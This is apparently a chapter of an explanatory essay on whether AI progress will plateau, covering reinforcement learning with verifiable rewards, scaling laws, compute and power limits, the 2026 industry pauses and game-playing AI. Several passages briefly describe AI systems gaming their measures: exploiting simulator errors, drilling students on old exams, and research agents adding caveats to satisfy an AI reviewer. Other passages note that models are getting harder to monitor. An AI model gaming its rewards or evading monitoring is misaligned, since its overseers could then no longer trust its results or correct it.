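Human graders stop being a limit when a computer can check the answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a developer collects problems such as programs with tests or mathematics questions with known answers. The model makes several attempts at each problem, often eight, and software gives each attempt a score of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A widely used method called GRPO then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

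advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that problem.

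Programs that learned board games from wins and losses went far beyond human players without any human grading of their moves.

The method also shows why ability beyond the frontier might cost more. A model might need about eight attempts for each success on one problem, but about 10,000 on a harder one. A developer can reduce the number of attempts by first training the model on problems of intermediate difficulty, if there are any. The spending can still be modest. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on this stage of training for its largest MiMo-V2.6 model.

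### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Because a right answer has to turn up before training can reward it, some researchers suspect that RLVR only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. They usually test this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then:

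pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. Pass@1 measures how reliable the model is, while pass@256 roughly indicates which problems it can solve at all.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

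A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 3% to 45%. The average chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts falls from 96% to 50%, because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

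The original models could also solve almost every problem that the trained models could. Yue and colleagues also found that the original models gave fairly high probabilities to the trained models' solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that RLVR does not extend a model's reasoning beyond that of the original model, but they limited this conclusion to current methods and left open whether much more training would change it. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's written solutions did expand the range of problems it could solve.

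Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with hundreds of attempts can sometimes guess the right one. They used another AI model to check the reasoning as well as the answer. When they counted only attempts where both were right, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its original version at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

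Lucky guesses can't explain everything, however. Yue and colleagues read some of the reasoning and found that the original models usually had at least one valid solution to the hardest problems they solved. They saw the same pattern in programming, where it is almost impossible to pass all the tests by guessing.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 tends to fall but explain the fall differently. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 on that problem is already almost 100%. More training on it can't add to the problems the model can solve, but it narrows the range of solutions the model tries. In their experiment, the last 15 of 20 rounds of training raised average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to only 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

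Some problems that the original model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable during training, but more problems stopped being solvable. Training the model only on problems that it had just failed eight times out of eight raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. This is decent evidence that the usual training recipe causes the loss. It's weaker evidence that the model gained new abilities, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts would still fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time.

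### How reliability turns into ability

A more reliable model is hard to tell from a more able one on long problems, because errors at each step compound, as they did in closing the monthly accounts. A model that gets each step of a 20-step proof right 70% of the time completes the whole proof about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises that rate to 95%, the model completes the proof 36% of the time without having learned any new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains the apparent new abilities of RLVR models in this way.

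A lot of professional work that looks too hard for a person may be like this, where each step is familiar but there are too many to get right in a row. Work that needs a new kind of step is different, and small experiments on it have given conflicting results.

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved larger puzzles, using arrangements of operations they hadn't seen in training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes models that made almost no progress on programming tasks for a long time and then improved suddenly, and interprets this improvement as a sign that they had discovered new procedures.

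Other experiments found firmer limits. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills separately usually failed problems that needed both, and they scored close to zero on most tests that needed a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to solve problems with three to five linked parts if it had first seen worked two-part examples. Without those examples, the model made no progress, even though it could do each part separately.

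Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a plausible way to reconcile these results. They built very small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what data each had been trained on. They first trained the models on arithmetic problems with two to ten operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths and measured pass@128.

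- On problems with two to ten operations, which the models already knew, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128.
- Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, improved pass@128 on those problems and also on problems with 15 to 20 operations.
- Practice that was too easy or too hard didn't bring the same consistent gains on longer problems.

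So reinforcement learning added ability at the limit of what a model could do. As the model improves, that limit rises, and problems that were too hard become useful practice. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly argues for giving models problems in a deliberate order. If developers can keep supplying slightly harder problems with reliable checks, nothing in this process would stop improvement at the level of the best human.

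Researchers still dispute whether training mostly selects among existing abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) found that RLVR changed which answers models gave but not how they internally represented errors in arithmetic. That supports the selection view, though only for one narrow kind of error.

Nearly all these experiments used far smaller models and much less training than the leading systems. They show that reinforcement learning can fail to extend what a model can do, and that the choice of problems matters a great deal. They can't show where the gains from the largest training runs will stop. Recent AI results on open mathematics problems are hard to reconcile with a strict limit at what people have already written, at least where software can check the proof.

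Even if Yue and colleagues are right, greater reliability alone would bring forward the date at which AI could do most cognitive work.

### Learning from experience

The computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, that AI should learn mainly from the results of its own actions. They accept much of the argument that imitating people keeps AI near professional level. In their view, human data can make a system competent at many things but can't take it beyond what people already understand. They also argue that if people grade a system's actions before seeing the results, it can't discover a strategy whose value the graders fail to see.

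Their answer is to reward AI systems for measured results. A health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a teaching assistant from exam results. Such systems would act over months or years and could develop ways of reasoning that don't copy human ones. The supply of experience would also grow as the systems improve, because they could attempt harder tasks. Genewein and colleagues likewise think that training on data from AI's own interactions, in simulations and in the real world, might overcome a shortage of good human data fairly smoothly.

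An AI can gain experience much more easily in a game or a formal proof than in most offices. GRPO needs several attempts at the same problem, but a company can't reorganise itself eight times from the same starting point and compare the results. The outcome of one reorganisation may take two years to appear, and by then it also depends on interest rates and on what competitors did. A simulated company would be much faster, but somebody has to build the simulation, and a system that exploits errors in it will seem to manage well there but do worse at a real firm.

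A measured result can also be a poor stand-in for the real aim. An AI teaching assistant that learns only from exam results could learn to drill students on old exam questions. People would still have to decide which results to measure, though they wouldn't have to know the best way to achieve them.

### Work that is hard to grade

Management, legal judgement and the choice of research questions can't be checked both quickly and reliably. If learning from people holds AI near the professional level anywhere, it should be in this kind of work. The best available test of this concerns research.

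In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and web access to produce a paper. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

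The agents handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Humans helped only with matters such as a software bug, a longer deadline and a request to write more clearly. Among the researchers' collaborators, nine of the 11 who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

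The papers themselves were bad. One got a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The reviewers criticised the choice of data and experiments, conclusions that went far beyond the evidence, and writing that was very hard to follow.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable, and both reviewers recognised some of their own early approaches among them. But when those ideas ran into difficulty, the agents dropped them after small, weak tests and settled for less interesting questions. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five. An AI reviewer repeatedly rejected the drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats when they needed to rethink the project. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

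Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The researchers disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They reran one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and saw most of the same failures, so the result probably doesn't depend on one model. But they couldn't test what was then Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research. Newer models have also come out since.

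The experiment shows AI agents below the professional level in mid-2026, but it doesn't establish a ceiling at that level. Some of the failures look like effects of learning from people. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the agents misjudged their time because they learned from human data, in which nobody revises a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. Published papers also leave out most of the approaches that researchers abandoned, so training on them provides few examples of when to give up. Developers could close both gaps by training agents on complete records of research projects, including the failures.

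### Whether skill carries over from checkable work

AI could become very good at hard-to-grade work without direct training on it if skills from mathematics and programming carried over. The evidence is mixed. METR found similar rates of improvement on messy and clean software tasks, which suggests that some skill carries over. Kirgis and colleagues saw an agent build and publish an iPhone app on its own, but a similar agent with a newer model later couldn't produce an acceptable research paper. They also cite an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models kept notes on what they had learned from a complex board game but still hadn't improved after 30 attempts.

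Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested transfer by putting the same arithmetic into different stories, such as ones about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Skills learned through reinforcement learning carried over to a story setting if that setting had made up at least 1% of the model's original training data, but not if it had made up 0.1% or less. Ordinary training text contains plenty about law and management, so models may already have enough exposure to those fields. But the calculations were identical in every story, while a negotiation and a proof have much less in common.

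Developers are also trying to extend reinforcement learning. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) proposes teaching models to reason from expert demonstrations in fields without an automatic check, but learning from demonstrations brings back at least part of the limit on imitation. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi used AI graders to look for flaws in solutions that simple pass-or-fail tests would miss. The research experiment is somewhat encouraging here because the AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts found. But both papers they reviewed deserved rejection, so the experiment didn't test whether they would recognise a good one.

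Graders don't need to be as good as the system they grade. Many people who couldn't write a great legal brief can tell which of two briefs is better, and their judgement doesn't have to be very reliable. If a grader picks the better brief 60% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the majority of 101 such judgements is right about 98% of the time. Training on comparisons can therefore make a system somewhat better than its graders.

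Shared mistakes limit this vote just as they limited the chess players. If most graders prefer a confident brief to a correct one, training will produce confident briefs, however many graders there are. And once a system's plans are so good that graders do no better than chance at choosing between them, the graders' scores no longer contain useful information. In a field like management, further improvement would then require waiting to see which plans worked.

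## Whether compute, data, money or deliberate limits will level off progress

AI progress could also level off if its inputs stop growing as fast. Developers have used more chips, money and researchers every year, and none of these can keep growing at its recent rate forever. Companies or governments might also slow progress on purpose, and in autumn 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for this.

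### What is left if spending stops growing

Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware multiplies effective compute by 1.5 each year and that higher spending on chips multiplies it by 2.5. Hardware has improved at about that rate for six decades, but spending has grown at its recent rate for only one.

If companies spend the same amount every year, effective compute grows only through better hardware and the threefold gain from algorithms, so its growth slows from about 11 times a year to 4.5 times. The last column of this table shows when effective compute would reach a million times its January 2027 level.

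| What keeps improving | Yearly growth | Time for a tenfold increase | Millionfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 11.25 times | 11 months | 2032 |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5 times | 18 months | 2036 |
| Hardware, with algorithms gaining only 1.5 times a year | 2.25 times | 34 months | 2044 |
| Hardware only | 1.5 times | 5.7 years | 2061 |

In the third case, flat spending would slow the growth in the number of experiments researchers can run, because they test new algorithms on the same chips that the money buys. Algorithms would then probably improve more slowly too, unless AI took over enough of the research to make up for it.

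Effective compute keeps growing in all four cases, so a shortage of money alone would slow progress without setting a fixed ceiling. It also wouldn't stop existing AI from getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues cite studies in which the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or even 13, partly because suppliers were competing.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law describes how a model's prediction error falls as it gets more compute:

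error = floor + A / C^a

C is the compute, and researchers fit A and a to the results of past training runs. The floor is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect model can't predict with certainty whether a novelist will call a room cold or dark.

If a is 0.05, close to the value that OpenAI researchers measured in 2020, ten times the compute divides the reducible error by 10^0.05, or 1.12, which removes about 11% of it. Halving the reducible error takes about a million times the compute, which is six years of growth at the recent pace. In a formula that DeepMind published in 2022, the exponent is about 0.15, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible error, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute. Both formulas give diminishing returns, because each further tenfold increase removes the same share of a smaller remainder.

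A small fall in average error can make a big difference to what a model can do. Most of the error comes from failing to predict things that hardly matter, such as which of two synonyms an author chose. Suppose 89 of every 100 mistakes are of this kind and 11 are wrong figures in a calculation. If a better model fixes only the wrong figures, its error falls by just 11%, but it can now do the calculation. Small gains at each step also compound on long tasks, as in the 20-step proof.

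OpenAI has published figures for its own models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that all developers report log-perplexity, which is the average prediction error per token (a word or part of a word) on text kept out of training. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the main values:

- GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99.
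- GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could usefully reason in writing before it answered.
- Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity.
- A model at about 0.76 began to answer open mathematical questions that researchers had worked on for years.

The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 applies to every token, so its effect compounds over a passage. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the better model assigns a typical 100-token passage about ten billion times as much probability as the other model does.

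However, prediction error is only loosely related to ability. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 on this measure, despite being almost three years newer. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and models that reason at length, neither of which shows up in the score. He also doubts that lower perplexity by itself caused the jump in mathematics, since everything else about the models was improving too.

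So ability can rise a lot while prediction error stays the same, and we can't tell from a falling error which abilities will come next. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be.

Nobody knows the floor either, so it is hard to judge how much further the score can fall. With an exponent of 0.05, lowering the score from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times the compute if the floor is zero and about 9,000 times if it is 0.5. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki expects the score to improve more slowly near the floor, but expects each small improvement to bring a larger gain in ability. People could therefore mistake a flattening curve for a sign that AI had stopped improving.

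### Text, chips, power, money and people

Once developers have used all the good text, larger models can still learn more from it, but only up to a point. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had published the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Developers can reuse text a few times, add images and video, or have models generate practice material. They can also rely more on reinforcement learning, which depends more on tasks and scores than on text.

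OpenAI's models improved at predicting text unusually fast in 2026, at the start of Epoch AI's range. According to The Free Press Journal, the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. The improvement is good evidence that text had not yet become a hard limit. The evidence would be stronger if another company confirmed the result, because Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Thezvi doubts this but notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI may not have adjusted for a change in how it splits text into tokens.

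Chips show clearer signs of scarcity. The price of renting a given amount of computing power has usually fallen by about 30% a year, but Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. He puts the rent of an H100, a widely used AI chip, at about $2 an hour, and estimates that one chip can do the work of ten people at GPT-5's level of ability. That is 20 cents per worker-hour, so buyers could afford to pay far more.

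A rising price can mean that chip supply is holding AI back, but it also gives manufacturers a strong reason to build more factories. Todd estimates that all the world's computing power could run the equivalent of only about 100 million such workers. If effective compute grew tenfold in a year, that number would rise to a billion, though a more capable model would probably need more computing power per worker.

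Electricity supply is harder to expand quickly. Suppose a company's data centres use one gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, and better hardware and higher spending together multiply its computing power by 3.75 a year. If chips also do 1.4 times as much work per watt each year, the company's demand for power grows about 2.7-fold a year and passes 50 gigawatts after four years, roughly a tenth of average US consumption. Several companies can't all expand that much by 2030. Epoch AI nevertheless concluded in 2024 that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, with power and chips as the tightest limits. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, they will be close to that size in 2030, so on this estimate the trend could last until about then.

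AI companies have not been short of money so far. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Spending on chips grew more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year. But if it kept growing at that rate, $100 billion a year would become $3.9 trillion after four years, about 3% of the world economy. Investors would provide that much only if AI were already doing a large share of the world's paid work. A shortage of capital around 2030 would therefore be partly a result of disappointing AI, and would also slow later progress.

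The supply of researchers can't keep up for long either. A field that triples its staff every year needs 81 times as many people after four years, and there aren't that many good candidates. How much this matters depends on whether AI can do the work of the missing researchers, which the self-improvement loop also depends on.

### AGI by about 2030 or a marked slowdown

Todd argued in 2025 that compute and research staff can keep growing, and algorithms can keep improving, at recent rates until roughly 2028 to 2032. If AI can do most research or most office work by then, it can pay for further growth or speed up research itself. If it can't, progress slows markedly. Todd therefore expected the yearly chance of AGI to be highest in the next few years and lower afterwards.

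A slowdown after 2030 delays a forecast more if the forecaster thinks AGI is further away. Suppose effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year until the end of 2030, and spending then stays flat. A forecaster who thinks AGI needs four more tenfold increases in effective compute expects it in late 2030, so the slowdown doesn't change her date. One who thinks it needs ten would expect it in mid-2036 if the earlier growth continued, in late 2039 if spending stayed flat, and in 2047 if algorithmic gains also slowed to 1.5-fold a year. The slowdown therefore spreads forecasts out and leaves fewer in the mid-2030s.

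The sharp division between the two outcomes is a weak point. The limits on power, chips and money won't all take effect in the same year, and AI that falls short of AGI could still earn enough to fund several more years of growth. If spending grew 1.5-fold a year, for example, effective compute would still grow almost sevenfold a year.

Ord expects the slowdown to begin sooner, from 2027. He emphasises how much compute is needed to reduce error under scaling laws. When the exponent is 0.05, halving the error takes a million times as much compute. In his view, companies have relied since 2024 on two cheaper sources of progress, reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer before they answer. He argues that reinforcement learning now takes up too much of the budget to keep growing faster than the rest. Longer reasoning raises the cost of every use, whereas a developer pays for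 training only once.

The ECI showed no slowdown by September 2026. Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. That is slightly faster than the 14 to 15 points a year in Epoch AI's trend since 2024. OpenAI's figures for text prediction are also some evidence against Ord's forecast, because they suggest that the older kind of training has started to produce gains again. But his forecast is for 2027 onwards, so steady progress in 2026 doesn't refute it.

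Some of the 2026 gains may also be hard to repeat. Anthropic's Mythos was roughly on the ECI trend by outside estimates, but on Anthropic's own version of the index, it made six months' worth of progress in about two months. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance or, as Ord also argues, the one-off effect of an unusually large training run, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models. He suggested checking whether Mythos reached an 80% time horizon of about six hours, as Anthropic's index implied. METR measured about three hours, though its later report on Anthropic found that progress there had sped up.

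### Why the data can't show a bend in advance

Growth in a finite system usually follows an S-shaped curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

y = K / (1 + e^(−g(t − m)))

Here K is the ceiling, g is the early growth rate, and m is the time at which y reaches half the ceiling. Long before m, the S-curve is nearly the same as the exponential K·e^(g(t − m)). The fraction by which it falls below that exponential is y/K, the share of the ceiling already reached, so at 10% of the ceiling it is 10% lower.

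If y grows tenfold a year, it goes from 1% of the ceiling to half of it in about two years. To detect the ceiling two years before the halfway point, a forecaster would therefore have to notice that y was 1% below where exponential growth would put it. A ceiling a hundred times higher would produce almost identical data up to that point. METR's measurements are far too imprecise to show such a small difference, since its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

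A long run of exponential progress is thus poor evidence either that no ceiling exists or that one is close. Genewein and colleagues think that friction will eventually slow very fast growth, but that nobody knows when. Scores on a single benchmark are even less informative, because they have to flatten as they approach 100%. The ECI partly avoids this by adding harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. To predict a slowdown, forecasters have to study the inputs, which point to a date, some time around 2030, more than to a particular level of ability.

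Given this uncertainty, official bodies describe several possible futures. The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts write for some 30 governments, considers it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow or level off, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate sharply if AI speeds up research. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the fastest, AI matches or surpasses people in most or all mental abilities by 2030.

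Neither body gives a date for the automation of cognitive labour, but in spring 2026 Todd expected something like AGI in three to four years if the trends continued, and in one to two years if they accelerated. A scenario in which progress stalled in 2025 is already out of date, though progress could still stall later.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies have begun to hold back training on purpose. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. The same month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for improving AI's abilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up, and added that progress "will still seem fast." Altman agreed and, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, said that pacing means going more slowly than companies could, without stopping.

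On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). Amodei calls this substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move over 100 more, including some who lead work on new abilities.

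A six-week delay postpones Anthropic's next generation of models by about six weeks. It postpones the date when any company first reaches a milestone by six weeks at most, because a competitor may get there first. That is far less than the uncertainty in any forecast of when AI could do most cognitive labour. The transfer of researchers could matter more if it lasts.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, since only the company knew the original date. The blogger still believes Anthropic delayed something, because it disclosed the delay in its stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a similar Washington Post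 observation about the leading companies in general.

Amodei has also proposed a law aimed at recursive self-improvement, which would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version. If one turn of the self-improvement loop takes six months, the law would make it a third to a half longer, and a milestone four turns away would arrive 8 to 12 months later. This is an upper estimate, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. The law would cause almost no delay if AI contributes little to research.

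His other main proposal could stop progress for longer. Regulators would block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds of ability unless safety had improved to match. Diario TI notes that he prefers this to a cap on computing power but gives no values for the thresholds. Without those values or a way to predict how long the safety work would take, nobody can say when the proposal would stop progress or for how long.

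### A cap relative to people

Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, described an emerging push in October to limit how intelligent language models may become, which he had heard people discuss at a conference in Berkeley. OpenAI's leaders soon took up a version of the idea. In *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay that accompanied a post by Altman on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ask for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people." They argue that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable.

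They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. They think perplexity, used with other tests, is the most promising way to define those thresholds. To pass the first one, developers would have to show that their model is monitorable, meaning that people can follow what it is doing and why.

A cap well above the level of the best human experts would limit superintelligence without changing the dates for most cognitive work. The first threshold might take effect much earlier. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that OpenAI finds models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, and that Altman expects monitorability and alignment to be the first constraints. If the threshold is just below the level needed for most office work and monitoring takes five years to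 improve, the date for that work is delayed by up to five years. The essay gives no number for the threshold.

Regulators also couldn't rely on a perplexity limit alone, because a company could comply and still automate much more work through later training. OpenAI's models became much more capable between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 with hardly any change in perplexity. A smaller problem is that companies split text into tokens differently, which makes their scores harder to compare, but Microsoft has already reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's own test set.

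In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks Amodei's proposals fall well short. He argues that making the risks very small requires many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is too short for the United States to slow down for that long alone. Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so if only US companies stopped, Chinese developers could reach the same milestones about a year later. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international agreement.

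Such an agreement is the only proposal here that could move the forecast dates by many years, and its effect would depend on whether it covered chips. If all developers stopped training and research for two years but kept buying chips at the recent rate, they would have 14 times as much computing power when they resumed. That equals about 13 months of normal growth in effective compute, so the pause might delay AI by only about 11 months once developers had put the new chips to use.

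## How far AI has already gone past the best humans

AI overtook the best humans at several board games years ago, so games show what happens to progress when programs reach the human level. If something about that level limited machines, programs would have improved more slowly as they approached the best players, or soon after passing them. Games have fixed rules and a best possible result, but research mathematics has no best possible result. Since May 2026, AI has solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

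### Decades within the human range

In 1957 a chess program played at about the level of a human beginner, which is about 800 points on the usual rating scale, where an average player has 1500 and a professional 2200. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes this figure from a book that gives no source for it. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above both the human record at the time, Garry Kasparov's 2851, and the 2882 that Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but a six-game match is too short to prove which player was stronger. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, which uses the same Swedish list of program ratings as AI Impacts, dates the point when programs overtook the best humans to 2005.

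*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) found that Go programs were better than human beginners by 1987 and passed the top player in 2017. The dates for draughts (checkers) come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), which relies mostly on Wikipedia and warns of discrepancies there.

| Game | First program | Beginner level | Professional level | Champion level | Beginner to champion |
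|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 1957 | 1983 | 2006 | 49 years |
| Go | 1968 | By 1987 | 2015 | 2017 | More than 30 years |
| English draughts | 1951 | About 1956 | 1990 | 1994 | About 38 years |

Each date for professional level is the date of a landmark result. In 1983 Belle, a machine built at Bell Labs, earned the US chess title of master. In 1990 the draughts program Chinook qualified to play the human world champion. In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European Go champion 5–0. Going from professional to champion level therefore took 23 years in chess, four in draughts and less than two in Go.

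Yampolskiy (2020) claims in *Human ≠ AGI* that once AI can learn a field, it will quickly go from below the human level to far above it. Programs took decades to go from beginner to champion, which doesn't fit this claim, although Go programs covered the last stretch quickly. For much of that time, programmers were waiting for faster computers and better methods, so those decades are weak evidence of how long a modern system would take in a new field.

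These ratings are more useful for checking whether progress slowed at the human level. Chess programs gained about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since programs passed the human record. The 1957 rating is uncertain, and faster computers account for part of the gain in both periods, but the ratings show no sign of a slowdown at the level of the best humans.

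### The size of the lead

The rating scale takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo. It converts the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score, with a win worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

If A is 750 points ahead, the exponent is −1.875, the power of ten is 0.0133, and A's expected score is 0.987. Over 100 games, that is equivalent to about 97 wins and three draws. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 200 gives 0.76.

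After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant, often 10 for top players, times the difference between the actual and the expected score. At that value, a favourite with a 750-point lead gains only 0.13 points for a win but loses almost five for a draw, so it has to win nearly every game to keep its lead.

The best chess program of July 2020 was rated 676 points above Carlsen's peak, which would give it an expected score of 0.98 against him. In 2025, another rating list put the leading program, Stockfish, at roughly 3632, about 750 points above Carlsen's peak. These comparisons are loose because programs now earn their ratings almost entirely against other programs.

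Handicap games are a more direct test. In 2016 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best chess players, lost a four-game match to the program Komodo by 2½ to 1½, even though Komodo started each game at a disadvantage, such as a missing pawn. In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones, though professionals normally play each other without any. Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in 2017, lost a game to the program Fine Art in January 2018 despite a two-stone head start.

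### Why chess ratings flatten

In *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, the writer Hugh Howey sees the chess ratings as a sign that intelligence has a limit. He points out that programs quickly passed people and then slowed down somewhere above 3,500, much as the best humans seem stuck near 3,000. He thinks AI in general will probably reach a limit like ours, but at some multiple of our level.

Draws are a simpler explanation. Most experts believe that chess ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, though nobody has proved it. The closer two programs come to perfect play, the more of their games they draw, so the formula gives them similar ratings. Suppose a perfect player drew 90% of its games against today's best program and won the rest. Its score would be 0.55, and its rating would be only 35 points higher. If it drew 98%, the difference would be seven points.

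The same effect appeared in a real match, in which DeepMind's AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing six and drawing 839. AlphaZero won about 26 times as often as it lost, but because most games were draws, it scored an average of 0.5745 per game, which corresponds to a lead of only 52 Elo points.

Stronger programs still gain a lot in games where draws are rare, which they should not if Howey were right that extra intelligence was ceasing to help. In Go, the usual scoring rules out draws by giving one side an extra half point. Five months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, a new version beat the old one in 89 games out of 100, a lead of about 360 Elo points. In computer chess, wins become much more common when tournament organisers make programs start from lopsided positions, which reveals differences in skill that the normal starting position hides.

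Ratings can't be compared as multiples either, as Howey does. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change none of the expected scores, so a rating of 3,500 is not meaningfully 1.2 times a rating of 2,900. Howey may well be right that chess programs are near a limit, but it is a limit of chess, and even on his reading it is well above the best human players.

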